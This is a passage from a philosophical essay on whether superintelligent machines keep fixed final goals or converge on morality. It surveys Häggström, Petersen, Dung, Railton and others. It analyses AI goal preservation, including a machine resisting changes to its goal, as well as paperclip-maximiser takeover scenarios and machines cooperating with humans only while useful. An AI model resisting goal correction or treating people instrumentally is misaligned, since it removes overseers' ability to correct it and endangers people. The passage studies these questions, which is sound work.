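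Häggström is less sure whether a superintelligent machine would choose to reflect on its final goals. It would certainly think about its instrumental goals, since working out which of them to pursue is a large part of being intelligent. People seem to find it useful to step back and consider their lives from outside, and they do so more than other animals. Perhaps a superintelligent machine would do so even more, but Häggström admits this is a wild extrapolation and says the answer may depend on how its designers built it.

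His main argument is that reflection would rarely lead a machine to revise its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 1,000 paperclips a day for the next 100 days, and something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. Keeping its goal would give the world 100,000 paperclips and no wetlands, while switching would give it some wetlands and no paperclips. Because the machine has not switched yet, it still judges these outcomes by the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal. A machine devoted to ecosystems that considered switching to paperclips would refuse for the same reason. Goal preservation therefore requires only that a machine use its current goal to evaluate a change of goal.

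The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not stop valuing paperclips above all else and see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper measure. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its actual final goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by that measure, and then to pursue that instead.

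He does accept that a true paperclip maximiser could change its goal under pressure. In his example, an even more powerful machine that wants to preserve ecosystems captures it and can read its goals from its code. If the paperclip maximiser refuses to adopt the captor's goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maximiser compares the number of paperclips in each case and rewrites its goal at once. From then on it really does want to preserve ecosystems, although it considered only paperclips when it decided to change.

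Whether the ultimatum works depends on how the machine makes decisions. Häggström notes that it seems not to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial approach that its proponents developed partly to make agents immune to blackmail. Such an agent would have a policy of refusing to give in to threats, so that others would have less reason to threaten it.

Bostrom lists other situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

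- Other agents may be able to see its goals, and may refuse to deal with it unless it has trustworthy ones. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that makes itself want to honour contracts so that others will sign them.
- Others may simply prefer it to have different goals, and it may have reason to please or frustrate them.
- It may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts from compassion.
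- Part of its goal may take up a lot of memory and almost never affect a decision, so it deletes that part to save space.

People sometimes choose to change what they value, too. A couple who do not particularly like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to value their child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that they may already want to become people who care about someone in that way, or may want a role in life that brings such a change. In every case on his list, the agent also judges the change by what it wants beforehand.

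*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can give up a goal without making an instrumental mistake. In a critic's simplified version of its example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, but does not press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she is not neglecting the means to anything she wants. She seems at no point to be instrumentally irrational.

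The critic replied that there is one, when Marian decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows that her decision will prevent it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues in its defence that a goal's failure doesn't matter once nobody has the goal. That would be correct if Marian wanted only to satisfy whatever wishes she had at the time. But on the first day she wants the wall to be blue, and it will not be blue whether or not she has stopped caring.

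The disagreement is about which goal an agent should use to evaluate a future in which its goals have changed. One contributor cited Tom Everitt and colleagues' result that an agent will resist a change of goal if it evaluates the future by its present goal. An agent that instead judged each future day by the goal it would have on that day would want to give itself a very easy goal as soon as possible, so engineers would have little use for it. The defence also includes the concessions that the paper has a narrow target and that machines might preserve their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

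Whether Marian breaks a rule matters less for prediction than what a machine like her would do. A machine that picked the action most likely to produce a blue wall would press the button. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to promote a goal. If it means making the goal more likely to be achieved, pressing the button clearly does so. Gallow also finds, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, that decision theory gives agents some bias towards preserving their desires, though he thinks this only weakly supports Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe.

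### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström thinks that Müller and Cannon use "accessible" in two senses when they say that some thoughts are not accessible to the Go player. They could mean that the machine cannot consider whether a thought is true, or that it cannot conclude that it is. A superintelligent machine can consider anything that people can, including whether it is better to keep promises. But greater intelligence does not make every conclusion easier to reach. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes the ability to reject falsehoods.

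He then argues that the Go player would reject the moral thoughts as false. One of them is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. But if "negative utility" means fewer victories at Go, and the number of victories is one of the things held equal, then killing everyone has zero utility.

This is too quick, since Müller and Cannon presumably did not mean victories at Go. They meant something more like suffering and the loss of what people value, and in that sense the machine should agree that the thought is true. Häggström covers this possibility with a different example. The machine could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments more often than sparing them, and reply that it cares about Go and not about the Ten Commandments. This is a better answer than calling the thought false. The machine can both consider the thought and accept it,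 and still have no reason to play differently. (An exception would be an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, and he accepts that this would defeat most of his argument.)

The machine would need some of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon say it could not have. One is that world domination would involve suppressing others and might cause suffering. Without realising this, it would be unprepared when people fought back. Another is that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. It could accept this because inconsistent goals would waste resources that it needs for Go.

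People change their goals more readily than the Go player does, but Häggström suggests that this may be because they are confused about what they want. They try out one purpose after another until something feels right, and others can easily influence them in the meantime. The closest human equivalent to the machine he can think of is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The example supports his claim that a single-minded agent can plan clearly, but it is an odd way to show that single-mindedness is a sign of insight, because many addicts would be glad to stop wanting the drug.

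### Whether all intelligence is instrumental

All the reasoning in these examples, including the reasoning that leads the captured machine to give up paperclips, serves a goal. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve "one goal or another". He proposes to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. Both premises of the argument for existential risk would then be about the same kind of intelligence, so there would be no equivocation.

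It is not clear what Häggström would accept as a counterexample to the claim that all intelligence is instrumental. Suppose a woman in advertising decides on reflection that her career is not worthwhile and retrains as a midwife. Häggström could say that she had wanted a worthwhile life all along, and that her reflection served this goal. He could say the same about anyone who changed any goal for a reason. If so, no example could refute the claim, because it would only reflect how he has chosen to describe minds. He answered Lindenfors in this way, by attributing a different final goal to any machine that revised its goal. Häggström admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because he assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

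To this extent he restates the definition. But the charge of equivocation can be answered without a claim about all intelligence. There is no contradiction in a machine that has general intelligence in the sense the singularity claim requires, outperforming people in virtually every field, including ethics examinations, and that uses all of these abilities to win at Go. The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary then separates thoughts that help the machine win from thoughts that do not. A machine that spends its time on whatever improves its chances has a reason to think about its power supply, because doing so helps it win, whereas asking whether Go matters would not.

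Müller and Cannon are right that the argument for existential risk has to assume, though its defenders often don't say so, that a machine's final goal can stay fixed while every other part of its thinking improves. Goal preservation makes this plausible for an agent that has a definite goal and compares its options by it, but gives much less reason to expect stability in an agent whose goals are unclear or conflicting. Müller and Cannon also say that they could well be mistaken, and that very capable machines with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage if people designed or used them badly.

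They also consider a defender who says that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals. They object that such a person could call human extinction a risk only by his own ethics, and could not discuss it with someone who welcomed it. Häggström, who doubts that there are objective moral truths and discusses ethics almost every day, calls this a straw man. His complaint is fair, because a swimmer can avoid sharks, and persuade other swimmers to avoid them, without thinking that the sharks are morally mistaken.

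Häggström credits Armstrong with a helpful way to picture the possibilities between goals that stay fixed and goals that always converge on the true morality. In this picture, an agent's final goal is a point that moves as the agent revises the goal, and the question is where the point can come to rest. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could rest almost anywhere. If intelligence led every agent to the same true morality, there would be only one resting place. There might also be a moderate number, each reached from its own range of starting goals. Designers could not then give a machine any goal they liked and expect it to last, but they could try to give it a starting goal that would lead to a good resting place.

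### A goal too vague to act on

The paperclip maximiser in these examples has a precise goal. Petersen doubts that a real one would, because "maximise paperclips" is vague. It does not settle whether staples count, or C-clamps, or wire loops only 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap if used, or clips in a computer simulation. It also leaves open whether something counts as a paperclip if nobody could ever clip paper with it, because the machine is turning the paper and the people into more paperclips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous.

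Programmers could answer some of these questions beforehand, but there would always be more, so the machine would have to learn the rest of its goal. Petersen thinks this is even clearer for a goal such as human happiness, which nobody knows how to write in a programming language.

Learning an instrumental goal is not puzzling. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. It used winning as the standard for learning what else to value. It learned to value its queen more than its knights because it tended to win more often when it kept the queen, but it sacrifices the queen when that will win the game.

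A final goal seems to have no such standard above it. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have fallen short of some further standard, and meeting that standard was already the machine's real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has not learned anything. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma" because it supports Hume's view that beliefs cannot change what people want unless they already want something else. Häggström used essentially the same argument against Lindenfors.

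People nevertheless seem to learn final goals. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge at first cares only about money but comes to care about good cheer and other people, and readers think he has improved, not merely changed. Perhaps he always wanted to be happy and found a better means to it, but happiness is so vague an aim that it is hard to separate finding a means to it from deciding what it consists in. Petersen quotes Aristotle's remark that calling happiness the chief good "seems a platitude" until someone gives a clearer account of it.

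He therefore turns to specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making an overly abstract goal more specific. For example, a retired teacher might resolve to do something useful for her town before deciding whether that means running a library, planting trees or standing for the council. Each would be a way of being useful, rather than a means to usefulness in the way that a bus is a means of reaching the library. She can reason well or badly about which to choose, even though she has no higher goal than usefulness to guide her.

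Bostrom has a different solution, which Petersen reports in the later paper. The machine is given the fixed goal of realising whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. It does not know what the envelope contains, so it studies the writer and revises its guesses. In the meantime it has good reason not to harm anyone, since that would probably go against the writer's values. The goal stays the same while the machine's beliefs about it change. Petersen is happy to call this learning a final value too. It would also satisfy Häggström, because the machine has a stable goal that it does not yet understand. The weakness is that the designers must first make sure the machine cares about the envelope.

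### Coherence as the standard

Petersen proposes overall coherence, rather than a further goal, as the standard for making a final goal more definite. The agent works out which of its beliefs and goals support or conflict with each other, then makes the changes that remove the most conflict. Any belief or goal can be changed. If one version of the paperclip goal both required and forbade clips shorter than 20 nanometres, the agent would have to revise it. Beliefs can also rule out versions of the goal, since a machine cannot sensibly aim to make paperclips from a material it believes does not exist.

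Petersen likens this to planning the tables at a wedding. The planner estimates how well or badly each pair of guests would get on, then looks for the seating arrangement with the highest total. Even a supercomputer generally could not find the best arrangement in a reasonable time, so the planner would have to settle for a good one.

Petersen shows how much such a calculation leaves open with the example of Howard Raiffa, a founder of decision theory who had to choose between Columbia and Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two universities on ten objectives. Petersen imagines a simpler version with three objectives and tries two sets of weights.

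| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Simple total | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Columbia narrowly wins on the simple total. Harvard wins if research counts most, and Columbia wins clearly if culture does. The scores are the same in each case, and each set of weights gives a consistent ranking. Petersen does not think the choice of weights is arbitrary, because people agonise over such decisions as though one answer would be better for them. This is reasonable for the Raiffas, who had needs and feelings that the numbers were meant to represent. After doing the sums, they spent a week acting as if they had decided, to see how they slept. A machine would have no such check unless somebody built one in.

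An agent can also achieve coherence too easily. If it may change its goals to fit its beliefs, it can remove a conflict by deciding that it never wanted what it cannot get, as Elster's fox did with the grapes. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. A paperclip machine that was short of wire might conclude that drawings of paperclips had counted all along. Its beliefs and its goal would then agree well, but it would not understand paperclips any better.

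There is also some doubt whether coherence escapes Hume's dilemma. Petersen first describes it as a standard substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal. Four years later, Petersen says one could call maximal coherence the true, final and unlearnable goal of such an agent, but adds that no agent could seek coherence alone, since it must have some wants to make coherent. This sounds more like a concession than a solution. Coherence can settle what a vague goal should come to mean, but the answer depends heavily on what the agent wanted at the start.

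### From coherence to ethics

Petersen nevertheless argued that a superintelligent machine with a vague goal would probably become ethical, and more ethical than any human. Coherence alone would not ensure this, because Gibbard's Caligula is coherent but unethical. The argument also depends on what the machine would believe about itself.

A coherent plan requires some cooperation with one's future selves, which Hortense lacks because she plots against herself every week. For software, though, the term "future self" is imprecise. A program can copy itself, merge memories with another program or replace most of its own code, and there may be no fact about which of the results is the original. Bostrom suggests it might be more useful to identify such agents by the goals they carry forward, which he calls "teleological threads". Petersen infers that the paperclip machine would see no important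 difference between a future self and a separate descendant if both pursued its goal.

He then applies the same reasoning to the machine's predecessors. The machine designs its successors to pursue its own goals, so it must recognise that its predecessors, including its human designers, built it to pursue theirs. It can easily guess why they wanted paperclips, and it will realise that they wanted useful ones, in a world that still has paper and people.

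The designer might have been a mad scientist who wanted to turn everything into paperclips. But she had predecessors too, and Petersen thinks the machine would see no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's. It would have to make all these conflicting goals coherent, just as it does with its own. He suggests that ethical reasoning is plausibly just forming one's goals by reconciling the goals of all creatures.

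Petersen's argument is least convincing when it turns from an agent's successors to its designers. An agent has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because their actions can advance or ruin its plans. Its designers' intentions are good evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but knowing what they meant does not give the agent a reason to want it. Humans have a similar relationship to evolution, which Petersen describes as having "designed" people to reproduce by making food, sex and caring for children rewarding. He says this does not make reproduction our one true final goal. A couple who use contraception may understand perfectly well what evolution "designed" them to do. A machine could likewise understand why people built it without taking that as a reason to share their goals.

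The lack of sharp lines between agents does not mean that a machine must give everyone's goals equal weight either. There is no sharp line between red and orange, but a ripe tomato is still much redder than a carrot. The machine could care most about goals closely connected to its own and hardly at all about the rest without being any less coherent. The imaginary scores for Harvard and Columbia pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The machine could form a consistent plan whether it gave each person's goals a weight of one or gave nearly everyone's a weight of almost zero. Ethics seems to require something like equal weights, and Petersen has not shown how the search for coherence would lead to them.

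A defender could reply that any unequal weighting would be arbitrary, and that a coherent agent would avoid arbitrary distinctions. This repeats the dispute between Parfit and Smith about Tuesdays. Calling it arbitrary to favour one's own goals over a stranger's assumes that it makes no difference whose goals they are, which is an ethical claim.

Petersen also acknowledges a large exception for goals that are defined exactly. Engineers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size, with permitted tolerances. A machine built to make as many of these as possible would have nothing left to learn about its goal, and people would "still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together. Six independent claims that are each 82% likely would all be true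 about 30% of the time. Even 30% seems generous, because the argument depends so much on the backward step and the equal weights.

By 2020 Petersen was calling his earlier argument pretty cold comfort and asking how people could deliberately give a machine good values to learn. He suggests starting it with many simple rewards. If the aim is human happiness, these might include smiles, laughter, people's own reports, contented sighs and freedom from coercion. A machine rewarded only for smiles might cover the planet with tiny smiling faces, but one that had to balance dozens of such signals might eventually form the theory that a single thing, happiness, lies behind most of them, and pursue that. The plan still relies heavily on coherence, but the designers supply the ethical content. Petersen compares their task to inventing a recipe they may have only one chance to cook.

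### Judging goals as a form of intelligence

One can also reject the narrow definition of intelligence. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) use "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. They propose instead that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing is itself a form of intelligence. An agent with this ability could evaluate the goals people assigned to it, and could object to them or resist them. By this measure, a paperclip maximiser would lack intelligence as well as good sense.

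They defend the proposal by arguing that every definition of intelligence involves a choice about what to value. They regard intelligence as a thick concept in Williams's sense. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "economically valuable work", which leaves out much that people do well and care about. Bostrom's definition suits his purpose of prediction, but someone deciding what sort of machine to build might reasonably choose another.

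A new definition would not make the paperclip maximiser any less capable, as Yudkowsky's remark about Dyson spheres implies. But the proposal could affect what engineers try to build, which is why Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider it important. They fear that researchers who equate intelligence with achieving given objectives will produce machines that carry out their designers' aims and cannot question them. They say the choice between obedient machines and machines that help people decide what to aim for is a question of values.

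Their proposal also needs a way to tell a good judge of goals from a bad one. Legg and Hutter could score an agent by the rewards it collected, but no comparable score exists for how well an agent chooses its goals. If a machine running a hospital decided that curing patients was not worth the effort, it would be questioning its assigned goal just as much as a machine that refused to build a bomb.

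Blili-Hamelin and colleagues end with a tradition that treats democracy as a kind of social intelligence, and do not offer a test for individual machines. In this tradition, associated with the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, a society finds out which goals are worth having by including everyone affected, trying things out, and listening to people who object to the results. Anderson's example is community groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Women used the forests most, but many groups admitted only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women had housework to do. Excluding the main users harmed the forests as well as the women.

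This is a different kind of answer to how an agent could judge its own final goal, because other people would do much of the judging. It suits humans fairly well, since most of them care to some extent what others think and have several goals that can conflict. It would work on a machine only if the machine's present goals already gave some weight to what the others decided. The Go player could attend every meeting, understand every objection and vote, and its goal would still be to win at Go.

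## The agent who knows what is right and is not moved

The Go player that understands every moral objection and carries on regardless has a human counterpart, whom philosophers call the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is utterly indifferent to them. Suppose Vera is a professor of ethics who advises hospitals on difficult cases, and other experts ask for her help when they cannot agree. One evening she finds a wallet in the car park. She can explain in detail why she ought to return it, but she keeps it. She thinks that keeping it is wrong, but this thought does not motivate her at all. She does not struggle with temptation or feel guilty afterwards.

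Vera is strange because people's motives usually follow their moral judgements fairly closely. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman thinks she should keep a promise rather than help a stranger in need, and she feels some pull towards keeping it. If she changes her mind about which matters more, the pull usually changes too. Most beliefs aren't tied to motives in this way. Someone can believe that a certain antibiotic is the best cure for an infection and feel no inclination to take it, because she is well.

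If a mind like Vera's is possible, a machine could learn all of ethics and still be dangerous. Otherwise, moral knowledge alone might restrain it. What Vera lacks also matters. She seems intelligent, but one could say that she is irrational or does not really believe what she says about the wallet.

### Moral truths that compel

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considered whether moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, would undermine the orthogonality thesis. By itself it would not. There might be moral truths that no machine could discover, or that a machine could discover and ignore. As Häggström explained in his later reply to Müller and Cannon, a critic of the thesis needs three claims:

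- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them must act on them.

If all three are true, and killing people for their iron is wrong, a paperclip maximiser that became intelligent enough would find this out and stop. Häggström calls the combination a "tall order" and is sceptical of it, but he thinks it deserves some probability. Someone who gives each claim a 50% chance and treats them as independent should put the chance that all three are true at one in eight. She should then lower her estimate of the risk from superintelligent machines by at most an eighth.

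Even that discount assumes the moral truths favour human survival. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if pleasure were the only thing that mattered morally. A machine that acted on this truth would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machine would convert almost everything else.

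The philosopher J. L. Mackie found the claim that moral knowledge compels action in Plato's *Republic*, where philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because anyone who knows the Form of the Good will pursue it, whatever else they want. Mackie thought that objective values would have to compel people in this way, which would make them unlike anything else in the world, so he concluded that there were none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers reject the idea that a grasp of morality would override every other motive. Moral realists can accept that someone might grasp a moral fact but fail to act on it because of weak will, temporary irrationality or a lasting temperament that blocks its influence.

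Moral internalism is a more modest view. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), states a strong version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a reason to do it or is motivated to do it. Dung concentrates on motivation. People can ignore the reasons they have, so only a claim about motivation would help predict what a machine will do. But strong internalism guarantees only some motivation, so Vera would have to feel a little reluctance about keeping the wallet, but she might keep it anyway.

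Many philosophers hold these views. In a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers by PhilPapers, which indexes philosophical research, 62% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% moral anti-realism (*Survey Results*). On moral motivation, 41% favoured internalism and 39% externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be required and have no motive to do it. Of those who answered that question, 12% were undecided and 6% found it too unclear (*Moral motivation*). A fifth of all respondents skipped it or did not know the subject well enough. In a set of mostly leading departments, internalism led by 35% to 30% in 2009, but externalism led by 33% to 30% in 2020.

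Dung quotes the survey's figures for specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, who favour realism by 65% to 26% and externalism by 45% to 41%. Including the "other" answers, each set adds up to about 103%, presumably because the survey counts anyone who endorses both answers under each.

The argument works only if realism and internalism are both true, and the survey's separate totals do not show how many philosophers accept both. If the two opinions were unrelated, about a quarter would. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower. The survey question also did not distinguish strong internalism from weaker kinds, which are of little use against the orthogonality thesis.

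### Moral ability without moral motivation

Before he discusses internalism, Dung answers a simpler argument, that more intelligent agents reason better about most subjects and so should reason better about morality too. In a short summary of his article, he illustrates this argument with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. (The physicist Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.) The example is weaker than it looks. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they did not need unusual insight to see what was wrong with the regime. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, supported Hitler enthusiastically.

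Dung can accept the example anyway. He grants that a superintelligent machine might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and at writing papers on ethics. But skill at answering moral questions is an ability, not a final goal, so the orthogonality thesis allows for it. A paperclip maximiser that discovered its goal was wrong would still usually have an instrumental reason to keep that goal.

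People do revise their final goals after moral reflection, however, so Dung has to explain why a machine would be different. He suggests that the final goals of humans may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to accept, because it would make friendship and justice mere means to eating and breathing, and because hunger strikers put a cause ahead of food. His better suggestion is that humans and machines are very different, and that the way developers train a machine may fix its goals independently of its reasoning, even if nothing similar is true of people.

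Strong internalism seems to threaten this answer, because it implies that if the machine sincerely judges that it ought to spare people, it must want to spare them, at least a little. Dung replies that this misreads strong internalists. Their claim is about what counts as a moral judgement, not about what effects moral judgements will have on those who make them.

Strong internalists usually accept that there could be people like Vera, who talk expertly about ethics but do not care about acting ethically. They deny only that such people mean what they say. R. M. Hare held that someone like her uses "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, roughly to report what other people think one ought to do. Other internalists hold that she is not fully competent with moral words. In Dung's view, none of these diagnoses implies that she is less intelligent. Her judgements fail to be genuine because they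 do not motivate her.

If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist can insist that it never made a genuine moral judgement. Dung calls this "not comforting". The reply changes what counts as a moral judgement but leaves the machine's behaviour the same. Similarly, a bank that called people borrowers only if they repaid could truthfully announce that all its borrowers repay, but it would lose as much money as before.

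His reply shows that the realist's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "know". If knowing that killing is wrong requires only the kind of understanding Vera has, an intelligent machine could certainly acquire it, but strong internalists do not think this understanding has to motivate the machine. If knowing requires a genuine moral judgement, that judgement would motivate the machine, but high intelligence may not be enough to produce it. Müller and Cannon accused the other side of similarly switching between two meanings of "intelligence".

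The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes virtue theorists, including John McDowell, who hold that a certain type of moral belief necessarily motivates. Such a belief is part of a more complete view of a situation, which depends on a wider understanding of how to live. On this account, Vera has failed to understand something about the wallet and its owner, so Dung is too quick to say that her failure has nothing to do with her intelligence. But a machine, like Caligula, might not need this fuller understanding to predict and plan.

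### Intelligent but not practically rational

A man with severe depression may judge that he ought to visit his sister in hospital and feel no inclination to go. A strong internalist has to say that he does not really think he ought to go, which seems wrong. Cases like his make conditional internalism attractive. On this view, moral judgement necessarily motivates anyone who meets a certain condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. The man's judgement can then be sincere, and his lack of motivation shows only that he does not currently meet the condition.

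The condition makes the view more believable but removes most of the protection. Being practically rational in this sense means, roughly, being moved by one's own judgements about what one ought to do, which is different from being good at getting things done. The depressed man may know exactly which bus goes to the hospital and how disappointed his sister will be. A machine might have flawless knowledge of this sort and permanently lack the disposition that he has temporarily lost. Conditional internalism does not imply that such a machine would care. We have even less reason to expect a machine to be psychologically normal, if that means normal for a human being.

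Bostrom left room for such an agent when he first stated the orthogonality thesis. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that there are moral facts which motivate everyone who fully comprehends them. He wrote that the thesis could still be true if an agent with impeccable instrumental rationality could lack "some other faculty constitutive of rationality proper", or a faculty needed to comprehend those facts fully. An agent that makes sincere moral judgements and stays unmoved would lack a faculty constitutive of rationality. The virtue theorists' version of Vera would lack one needed for full moral comprehension. Bostrom added that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain, so it could be superintelligent even if a gap in its moral understanding spoiled some of its plans.

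| View of moral judgement | Does Vera judge that keeping the wallet is wrong? | What does she lack? |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | Yes | The desire to do what is right |
| Conditional internalism | Yes | Practical rationality or a normal psychology |
| Strong internalism | No, though she says so | A genuine moral judgement |
| The virtue theorists' view | Not with full understanding | A complete view of the situation |

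Only the virtue theorists' view gives any reason to doubt that Vera is highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, and that reason is weak if she can predict and plan without the complete view.

A machine that does what it thinks it morally ought not to do is not necessarily incoherent. It would be incoherent, and this might eventually disrupt its plans, if its judgement were about what it ought to do all things considered. But it may be judging only what morality requires, just as a visitor can know that a golf club's rules require a tie without thinking that he has any reason to wear one. If the machine regards morality this way, its attitudes are consistent and it meets the structural standard of rationality. It could still fail the substantive standard, if there are reasons to spare people and it does not respond to them. The amoralist is then intelligent and coherent, and whether she is also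 irrational depends on whether Parfit or Williams is right about reasons.

### Predicting people without sharing their morals

Some critics think that Bostrom's supposition about self-motivating moral facts would undermine his position more than he admits. A machine that planned to turn people into paperclips would have to outwit them, and so predict what they would do. If human behaviour depends on moral truths, the machine could not predict it accurately without learning those truths, which would then motivate it to abandon the plan. No machine could then be both superintelligent and harmful to humans, so a large part of Bostrom's graph would be empty.

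The critics allow a few exceptions. The machine's plan might be too small for people to notice, or its effects might be so remote that people would notice them too late. The machine might also be so powerful that nothing people did could affect it.

If this argument worked, it would count directly against the orthogonality thesis, because it is about which agents are possible. The step from prediction to moral knowledge has some appeal. Knowing where the planets are makes it easier to predict what astronomers will report, and a moral realist might think that people's conduct follows moral truths in a similar way. But people disagree about morality much more than astronomers disagree about planets. To predict nineteenth-century politics, a machine would need to know what slave traders and abolitionists each believed, but not which group was right. Even if its model of human behaviour contained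 some moral truths, they might not be in a form that could motivate it.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a post on an internet forum, argues that if moral realism is correct, superintelligent agents will probably have moral goals. The argument is that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including true moral beliefs if realism is correct, and that believing something is wrong is a very good reason and motive not to do it. The post disputes Armstrong's claim that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. It concedes that the argument does not refute Yudkowsky's weak thesis, which says only that a paperclip maximiser is among the possible designs.

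Every step in this argument is a general tendency, which need not hold for each subject. People who read a lot know more than others on average, but they do not necessarily know more about plumbing. The title is also too strong, because a strong externalist can reject the step from moral beliefs to motives, as a footnote acknowledges. Another defence of that step in the same footnote covers only "sufficiently rational" agents, and gives them a motive that other motives could outweigh. This is conditional internalism again, and it leaves open whether a very intelligent agent would be rational in that sense.

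One reader of the post looked for the supposed link in people using PersonalityMap, a website that predicts correlations between psychological traits. The site showed no meaningful positive correlation between scores on the ACT, an American university entrance test, and agreement with statements about doing good. This evidence is weak because it relies on people's own reports of how good they are.

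### Whether intelligence needs moral sensitivity

The arguments so far concern how moral knowledge would affect an agent that is already intelligent. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, considers how a mind becomes intelligent in the first place. If engineers could add ethics to a machine that is already intelligent, they could probably remove it without making the machine less capable. But if sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features develop from a common source, removing the latter might seriously damage the machine's ability to solve problems. Railton states this as a conditional and offers his evidence as suggestive.

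Much of it comes from early childhood. By nine months, infants can work out other people's goals from their behaviour. In their second year, they try to help a stranger who has failed at a task, without encouragement or reward. At three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist a rule from someone in authority if they think it unfair or unduly harmful. Railton argues that these habits help children to learn. An infant who refused to rely on her eyes until someone had proved them reliable would never learn anything, because any proof would have to reach her through her senses. Similarly, if she trusted no one until they had earned it, she would miss the experiences that teach her whom to trust. Her responsiveness also keeps adults interested in her. According to Railton, a two-year-old child is about as good as a chimpanzee of the same age at solving problems alone, and later pulls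 far ahead largely by working with others.

Railton also argues that adults use general abilities to make moral judgements. He asked his students at the University of Michigan about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone acts. About 80% would divert it on to a side track where it would kill one person, but about 75% would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. One popular explanation is that people recoil from using their own muscles to kill, so Railton described a case in which they could save the five by beckoning to a man across the track, who would step in front of the trolley and die. Between 60% and 70% still would not do it. Most students said they would trust a room-mate less for pushing the man, and they answered in much the same way about beckoning, but most said that diverting the trolley would not change their trust.

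He concludes that people judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, which takes the same skills as predicting how someone will behave. He admits that these were hardly controlled experiments, but brain imaging fits the idea. Moral judgement relies heavily on a brain network that also handles memory, imagining possible futures and working out what others are thinking.

The studies of adults support only half of what a critic of the orthogonality thesis needs. If moral judgement draws on general abilities, a machine with those abilities could easily become good at it, which Dung already grants. The critic also has to show that intelligence depends on moral concern. Dung says that a successful objection must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities, and that the objections he considers do not attempt this. That seems unfair to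 Railton, whose account of infancy does attempt it, and a child who cared nothing for other people might indeed learn less.

Unlike the child, a machine can read what millions of cooperative people have written without first having to win their affection. When it needs help, it can cooperate for the sake of its own goal. Pirates shared plunder by agreed rules and robbed everyone else. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser could exchange information completely honestly because they would all have the same goal. Railton thinks superintelligent machines should be able to see that humans are worth more to them as partners than as "peons or fodder". That might be true for a while, but it gives the machines a reason to treat people well only while people have something useful to contribute.

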